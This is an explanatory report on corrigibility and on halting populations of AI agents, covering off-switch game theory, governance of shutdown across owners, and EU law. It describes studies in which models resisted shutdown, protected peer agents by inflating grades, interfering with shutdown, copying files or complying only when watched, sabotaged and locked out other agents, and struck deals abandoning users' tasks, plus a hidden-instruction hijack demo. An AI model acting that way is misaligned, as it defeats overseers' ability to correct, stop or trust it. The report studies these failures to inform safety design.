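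Suppose an agent thinks a purchase has a 60% chance of gaining its owner $100 and a 40% chance of losing $100. Buying at once is worth $20 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the owner knows which purchases are good, waiting for the owner's approval is worth $60 on average, because the owner would block a purchase that loses money.

Owners make mistakes, and in this example each percentage point of error costs $1. The agent should therefore wait unless the owner is wrong more than 40% of the time. If the owner is wrong more than 5% of the time, an agent that is 95% sure of the gain should buy without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch, because the passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool.

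An agent can also be so uncertain that it asks too often to be of much use, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out.

The argument assumes that the agent's only goal is to satisfy human preferences and that it learns about them from what people do, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) spells out. Developers do not build today's language models to meet these conditions exactly. The game therefore explains when deferring makes sense for an agent, but it can't predict whether a particular model will defer.

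### When corrigibility carries over to a group

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, studied an early two-agent version of the game. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask more generally whether a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible. Their definitions use an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

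- An agent is individually corrigible if, when all the others are off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off.
- A group is corrigible if it is an equilibrium for all the agents to wait, and if there is no equilibrium in which an agent would do worse by waiting than by acting or switching off.

The agents and the human all receive the same payoff, so none of the agents is selfish. The agents differ only in what they expect that payoff to be.

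The human in the model approves an action worth u with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−u/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the human approves an action worth 2 about 88% of the time and one worth 0.5 about 62% of the time. If the agent's estimate of u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal and colleagues prove that a lone agent waits exactly when

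|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

With σ = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects more than 0.5 from its action acts without asking, and one that expects less than −0.5 switches itself off.

Agents that are each corrigible are also corrigible as a group if the value of their combined actions is the sum of the actions' separate values. Agent 2's choice then adds the same amount to the value of each of agent 1's three options, so it can't change which is best. This holds even if the human makes mistakes, because the human is equally likely to approve one action whether or not the other goes ahead. The proof works for any number of agents.

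The result can fail if the combined value of the agents' actions differs even slightly from the sum of their separate values. Suppose two actions together are worth 0.15 more than their sum. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action would wait if it were alone. If the other agent acts, the first agent's action contributes 0.55, which is over the limit, so it acts too.

### The advertising example

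Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the failure with a firm that may run two advertising campaigns. Each of two agents controls one campaign and can launch it, ask the marketing manager first, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60, so the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are what each campaign would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 alone and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The manager knows the true values but makes mistakes, with β = 1.

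The table shows what each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Both agents are individually corrigible. With the other one off, each expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting.

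But they don't both wait when both are running. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects 0.41 from acting and 0.39 from waiting, so it acts. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Agent 1 keeps acting, because it now expects −0.10 from acting and −0.18 from waiting. Both agents acting is the only equilibrium without random choices, and each expects less from it than from both waiting.

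Each agent launches its campaign because the manager might wrongly leave it out if the agent waits. If agent 1 waits while agent 2 launches, the manager can run both campaigns or only agent 2's. Agent 1 expects agent 2's campaign to do badly alone, and knows the manager may make the mistake of running only that one. Agent 1 prevents this by launching its own campaign. Agent 2 reasons the same way.

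Once agent 2 acts, the formula applies to the difference agent 1's own campaign makes, 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂). Agent 1 expects this difference to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. Its variance is only 0.32, which lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.16. Agent 1, which was just inside the limit when it was alone, is therefore now far outside it.

### What the result depends on

The failure doesn't depend on the 0.01 margin. If the agents expected m from their own campaign and −m from the other's, then by the same formula it would be an equilibrium for both to act for any m above 0.3, while each agent would remain individually corrigible up to 0.5. In the lower part of the range between 0.3 and 0.5, it is also an equilibrium for both to wait, so the agents might end up in either.

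The agents' fixed beliefs matter more. Each knows that the other disagrees about both campaigns, yet neither changes its mind. If each gave the other's estimates as much weight as its own, both would expect zero from either campaign, and waiting would be best whatever the other did. Copies of one model with the same information would probably not start with opposite estimates, although copies with different owners and instructions might.

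A more reliable manager would also help. If β fell from 1 to 0.4, the manager would approve a campaign worth 0.48 about 77% of the time instead of 62%, and each agent would prefer to wait even if the other acted. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would always be at least as good as acting.

The agents in the model can't communicate, and communication would help more in some games than in others. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries' AI systems that detect a threat to undersea cables. Each country gains 6 if both systems wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gains 4 and the other gains 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, and a system should wait if it puts the chance of the other waiting above one in three. A believable message from the other system could persuade it of that. In the advertising example, a promise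 isn't enough, because agent 1 gains 0.02 by breaking it. The agents would need a binding agreement, which both would have reason to sign.

Agrawal and colleagues say in a footnote that they found failures under many ways of combining two results, including taking the better or the worse of the two, and they call such failures "the norm". They have left the supporting plots for an extended version. The failures may still require particular beliefs, and the published plots include regions where both agents wait. Some failures are also harmless for a halt, because the definition counts a group as incorrigible if an agent switches itself off without asking. In one of the two published plots for the 40/60 rule, all the failures with an equilibrium are of this kind.

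For circuit breakers, the most important assumption is that an agent can override the switch. An agent whose credentials have expired can't launch a campaign, whatever it expects the others to do. The result therefore applies to halts that rely on voluntary compliance, such as a message telling every agent to stop. Agents could reason the same way in that case, because an agent that stops while the others continue leaves the outcome to them.

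The paper suggests making the agents' contributions as close to additive as possible, charging each agent for its effect on the others, or rewarding them for waiting together. In the advertising example, separate budgets would make the values additive, and both agents would then wait. A bonus of 0.1 for waiting would also work, but a large bonus would lead agents to ask about everything. Nobody has tested any of these remedies on language models, and it is unclear whether the problem gets better or worse with a thousand agents.

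### How language models treat the shutdown of another agent

The evidence on corrigibility is disputed even for single models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a test in which Schlatter and colleagues told models, partway through a series of questions, that asking for the next one would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Some models did, but the paper argues that most of the results for twelve others could equally be evidence against widespread resistance.

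Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at Berkeley tested whether models would protect another agent from shutdown. They gave a model a routine job, such as grading another agent's work or clearing files from a server. The model could learn from documents or its own stored notes that it had worked with that agent before. If it did the job properly, the other agent would be shut down or deleted. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Song said the instructions never mentioned protecting the other agent.

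In Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the team reports that all seven models protected the other agent at least some of the time. They gave it a better grade than it deserved, interfered with the shutdown, moved its files to safety, or followed the rules only while they believed someone was watching. The highest rate, 99% in some conditions, was not typical. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown in 31% of runs when another agent was present, but rarely when alone.

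*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an outside replication with five of the models, mostly confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The models protected an agent more when they had worked well with it. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model. Both teams used a small language model to score some of the behaviour, and it may have misjudged some runs.

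The replication also tested whether loyalty among AI systems explains the behaviour, by replacing the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the agent. This fits a suggestion by John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai, reported in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), that models trained on human writing may be imitating human protectiveness. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute objects to describing the behaviour in human terms and says the models are "just doing weird things". The Berkeley team says it uses its term "peer-preservation" only as a description and doesn't claim that models have real intentions.

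Whatever the explanation, this behaviour is a problem for operators, because a monitor that inflates agents' grades is unreliable even if it does the same for human colleagues. It doesn't appear to be mere confusion. In almost all the runs where the model Kimi K2.5 protected the other agent, it wrote in its reasoning that this conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification, although a language model did this classification too. Some models, especially Claude Haiku 4.5, instead refused the job openly, which an operator can at least notice. A halt should not depend on one agent's report about another, or on an agent to carry it out.

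### Agents that stop one another

Agents with different goals instead try to shut one another down. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of its models.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, stopped one another's programs and disguised their own. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. In other runs, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in.

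The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the rest. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Anthropic tested only its own models, in a conflict it had set up deliberately, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents would fight in ordinary use.

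A truce among agents may not be what their owners want. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to keep whichever version ran fastest. The agent working in the language Rust had privately judged that Rust would probably win such a contest. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' tasks under a deal that no user had approved.

Anderson suggests that training agents to resist exploitation by other agents may tie them more closely to their current goals and make them less corrigible. But OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from other agents helped make those in the Hugging Face attack defer to their peers.

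None of these experiments ordered a whole group to stop and counted how many agents obeyed. Tests of single agents can't show how many would, because copies of a model tend to make the same choice. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does. Although the agents could talk, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time. So if a single agent obeys 99% of stop orders, about ten of a thousand copies might ignore each order, or all thousand might ignore the same one order in a hundred. A test of one agent gives the same result in both cases, and an operator can distinguish them only by repeatedly ordering a whole test population to stop.

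## Who has the power to halt agents that belong to many owners?

OpenAI could end its July test without asking anyone, because it ran all the agents. If the same agents had belonged to 200 companies, someone would have had to persuade or force each company to stop its agents.

### One owner, a shared agreement, or neither

Who can stop a population of agents depends on the same three settings that Reid and colleagues use to describe who can monitor it. If one organisation runs every agent, it can end a collective fault by switching agents off or revoking their access to tools. Reid and colleagues want a shutdown order to pass down to any helper agents, and they suggest time limits after which agents shut themselves down. They also warn against giving staff the power to approve actions but not to stop them.

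A company may wrongly believe it can switch off every agent in the population. For example, it may have built a customer-service agent to talk to people, but some customers now send their own agents, which the company can't switch off.

If several organisations accept common rules, for example by joining a marketplace, whoever runs the shared system can see the agents' combined activity and can cap use or suspend agents. A halt needs an agreement on who may order it and software that enforces it by rejecting requests from agents that carry on. Reid and colleagues compare this arrangement to aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine because both countries follow the same international framework. A halt can't undo everything, because once an agent has agreed a purchase with another company, its owner can't cancel the deal alone.

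On the open internet, each owner can stop its own agents and each website can block visitors, but no one can order all the agents to halt. Even the number of agents may be unknown. Papadopoulos and colleagues put the social network Moltbook at tens of thousands of agents, whereas Reid and colleagues cite a count of over 1.5 million, which security researchers could trace to only about 17,000 human owners.

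### Six places to apply a stop

Besides the operator, at least five others can stop agents. The speeds below are rough and assume that somebody has already decided to act.

| Who | What it can stop | How fast | What it might stop by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own agents | Minutes, if it has a complete list of them | Its own healthy agents |
| Model provider | Every agent that uses a model through its service | At the agent's next request to the model, often within seconds | The model's other users |
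| Cloud host | Everything on the computers it rents out | Seconds to minutes | Databases and websites on the same computers |
| Marketplace or platform | Whatever agents do on its own site | At the next request | Urgent orders from healthy agents |
| Issuer of credentials | Anything that requires a valid credential | At the next check, or when the credential expires | Unrelated work that uses the same credential |
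| State | Whatever companies under its jurisdiction can stop | Hours at best, often weeks | Whole services, if officials don't know what depends on them |

A cloud host can cut the power to an agent's computer, but it is poorly placed to bring the agent to a safe state because it may not know what the agent is doing. An operator knows best what its agents are doing but controls the fewest of them.

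### What a model provider's halt misses

Suppose 10,000 agents with 200 owners share a marketplace. Of these, 6,000 use provider A's model, 2,500 use provider B's, and 1,500 use openly released models running on their owners' computers. If provider A stops serving its model, the other 4,000 agents keep running.

Whether this is enough depends on the fault. If each affected agent had been passing the fault to 1.8 others on average, and agents mix at random, that number falls to 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72, so the outbreak dies out. But a group of agents attacking another company might continue with 4,000 members.

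Operators can also set up their software to switch to another model if the first doesn't respond. If half of provider A's agents switch, 7,000 agents remain active. Each affected agent then passes the fault to 1.8 × 0.7 = 1.26 others, so the outbreak continues. Provider A therefore needs provider B to act at the same time.

Provider A would also stop many agents that have nothing to do with the fault. If it serves 300,000 agents and can't tell which ones use the marketplace, 98% of those it stops are uninvolved. To avoid this, it needs the marketplace to supply a list of the accounts concerned.

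No single party can shut down every copy of an openly released model, because anyone who has downloaded the model file can run it without contacting the developer. The developer can take the file off its website, but existing copies keep working. A cloud host can still shut down agents that use such a model if they run on its computers, and a marketplace or payment service can block the agents that use it.

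### Stopping agents where they act

A platform can cut off an agent without knowing which model it runs on or who owns it. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were. But the agents may go elsewhere. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs in which hidden instructions made an agent open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram, a messaging service that the agent's owner didn't control.

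Payment services could stop a different set of actions. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which began in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop, its bank and the buyer's bank recognise purchases made by an agent. In principle, the banks could refuse all of these purchases and still let people pay. This would work well against a thousand shopping agents that push up a price, but not against agents that delete files.

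A general credential for agents would cover more agents if enough websites required it. Reid and colleagues note that the technical standards exist but that there is no widely trusted issuer. The closest model is Let's Encrypt, a free automated service that issues the certificates websites use for secure connections. A company can issue credentials to its own agents, but it has little reason to issue them to agents it doesn't control.

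Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because the issuer has no reliable way to tell every website that might accept it, so current systems use credentials that expire quickly. If they last a day, an agent can keep operating for up to 24 hours after the issuer decides to stop it. Ten-minute credentials shorten that delay, but 10,000 agents would then need 1.44 million renewals a day, and an issuer outage longer than ten minutes would halt them all. Reid and colleagues add that frequent renewal works poorly for long-running agents.

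### Why an operator won't pause alone

An operator whose agents follow the rules bears the cost of pausing them, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose ten companies' agents together cause a fault that costs each company $5,000. Each company that pauses its agents reduces the loss by $500 for all ten. Pausing costs that company $1,000 in lost work and another $1,000 in business from customers who switch to competitors that keep their agents running.

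A company that pauses alone saves itself $500 and the other nine a total of $4,500, but it loses $2,000. If all ten pause, the customers have nowhere else to go, so pausing costs each company only $1,000 and avoids a loss of $5,000. Even if the other nine pause, though, the tenth does better by carrying on, because pausing would save it only another $500 and cost it at least $1,000.

Nagaraj and Lee similarly find that, in their model of cyberattacks on connected agents, owners who decide separately spend too little on preventing attacks. The shortfall grows with the damage that a fault in one part can do to the rest. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails under repeated competition, because a company that limits its agents' use of a shared resource soon loses out to companies that don't.

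The companies that run the other points of control also have conflicts of interest. A marketplace that earns a fee on each booking loses money during a pause, and a model provider that stops its service may lose customers to a rival, so both may halt too late. A rule agreed in advance helps, because the companies can accept it before they know who will need to stop. It must bind all of them, as the trading halts bind every US stock exchange.

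Liability could also change the incentives, but it is hard to assign when no member is at fault. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, give the example of AI agents that move ventilators between hospital patients against the doctors' protocol. If a patient dies, the doctor didn't make the decision and the developer couldn't have foreseen it. They set four conditions for assigning responsibility to individuals:

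- Anyone held responsible must have contributed to the outcome.
- Nobody's responsibility may exceed what they could have foreseen.
- For every kind of outcome, somebody must bear a substantial share.
- The shares must add up to the whole.

Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that no system of individual responsibility can meet all four conditions once the agents are autonomous enough and people and agents influence one another in a loop. In a simplified example, if three people could have foreseen 10%, 20% and 30% of a harm, no one is responsible for the remaining 40%.

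The proof holds within a formal model that makes assumptions about how agents choose their actions, and the 3,000 groups used to check it were artificial. The law can also drop one of the conditions, as when strict liability makes a company pay for harm it couldn't have foreseen.

Tibebu and Shemtaga point to joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. In the example with ten companies, a company that expected to pay for everyone's losses would save $5,000 rather than $500 by pausing, so it would pause even if no other company did. But companies might then stop healthy agents at the slightest suspicion.

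### The case for leaving halts to operators

An operator knows which of its agents are doing work that is risky to interrupt, such as moving customer records or running a cold store. An outsider who stops them all at once without knowing this may do more damage than the fault.

A single switch is also a target. A criminal who obtained it could demand money not to use it, and a government could silence a critic by stopping the agents that run the critic's business. The switch can also halt agents by mistake. If ten operators each have one false halt a year, at different times, a tenth of the agents stop each time. One central switch with one false halt a year causes the same total loss of working time, but all the agents stop together and customers have no alternative.

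On the other hand, ten separate switches are less likely than one central switch to stop all the agents when that is necessary. If each switch works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten work only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), compared with 95% for a central switch. A few failed switches make little difference when the fault is an overloaded pool of calls. If ten companies with equal use together make 60,000 calls a day on a pool of 50,000, the pool recovers once any two of them stop. Even one failed switch matters far more in an attack that a single company's agents could continue.

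Splitting control of the central switch reduces both risks. Suppose three bodies each hold a key and any two can order a halt. If each is available 95% of the time, at least two are available 99.3% of the time. If an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing each key, the chance of stealing two or more is about 0.03%. Both figures are correct only if the three bodies fail independently, so the bodies shouldn't all use the same security software.

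Operators' local knowledge is a stronger reason to let them decide how their agents stop than whether they stop. A marketplace could order the halt and give operators five minutes to bring their agents to a safe state, then reject further requests from any agent still running. Operators would still handle the shutdown, which they know best how to do, and none could gain by ignoring the order. Agents that can do serious damage within five minutes need a shorter deadline.

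### What the law requires in late 2026

The best-known duty to make AI stoppable is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The duty does not yet apply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, credit checks and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards companies can follow to comply. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

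Article 14 applies to each system individually. If a company sells fifty recruitment agents as one system, the stop function should cover all fifty. If fifty companies each run one agent, the law requires fifty stop functions but does not require that anyone be able to use them together.

Article 26 also requires an operator to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used according to its instructions. This suits a collective fault unusually well, because the agents may all be working as intended. But the operator has to judge the risk of its own system, and it is unclear whether a system presents a risk if it does harm only in combination with others. This duty starts on the same dates as Article 14.

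The Act's rules on general-purpose models come closer to reaching a population of agents. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which could stop agents with many different owners. According to Legal 500, the Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026. But this is a power to regulate products rather than to halt agents in an emergency, and it has the same gaps as any halt by a provider.

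Since 2018, EU rules (Delegated Regulation 2017/589) have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders. This covers only the firm's own orders, but separate EU rules require exchanges to be able to halt trading for everyone on the exchange after a sharp price movement.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The measures concern how each company controls itself and don't include a joint halt, although the signatories include several of the providers that would have to carry one out.

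Guidance published in 2026 has the same gap. Reid and colleagues recommend three documents on governing single agents: Singapore's framework for AI agents, advice from Australia's signals intelligence agency and its partners abroad, and a list of the ten main security risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Their own report covers whole populations, but it offers a choice of controls without prescribing any.

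Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought operators together to agree on a halt across platforms. They also consider it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one. A marketplace that stopped everyone's agents on a false alarm might have to pay for missed deliveries, and competitors that agreed to stop trading together might be suspected of running a cartel. Stock exchanges face less of this risk because they halt together under rules their regulator has approved.
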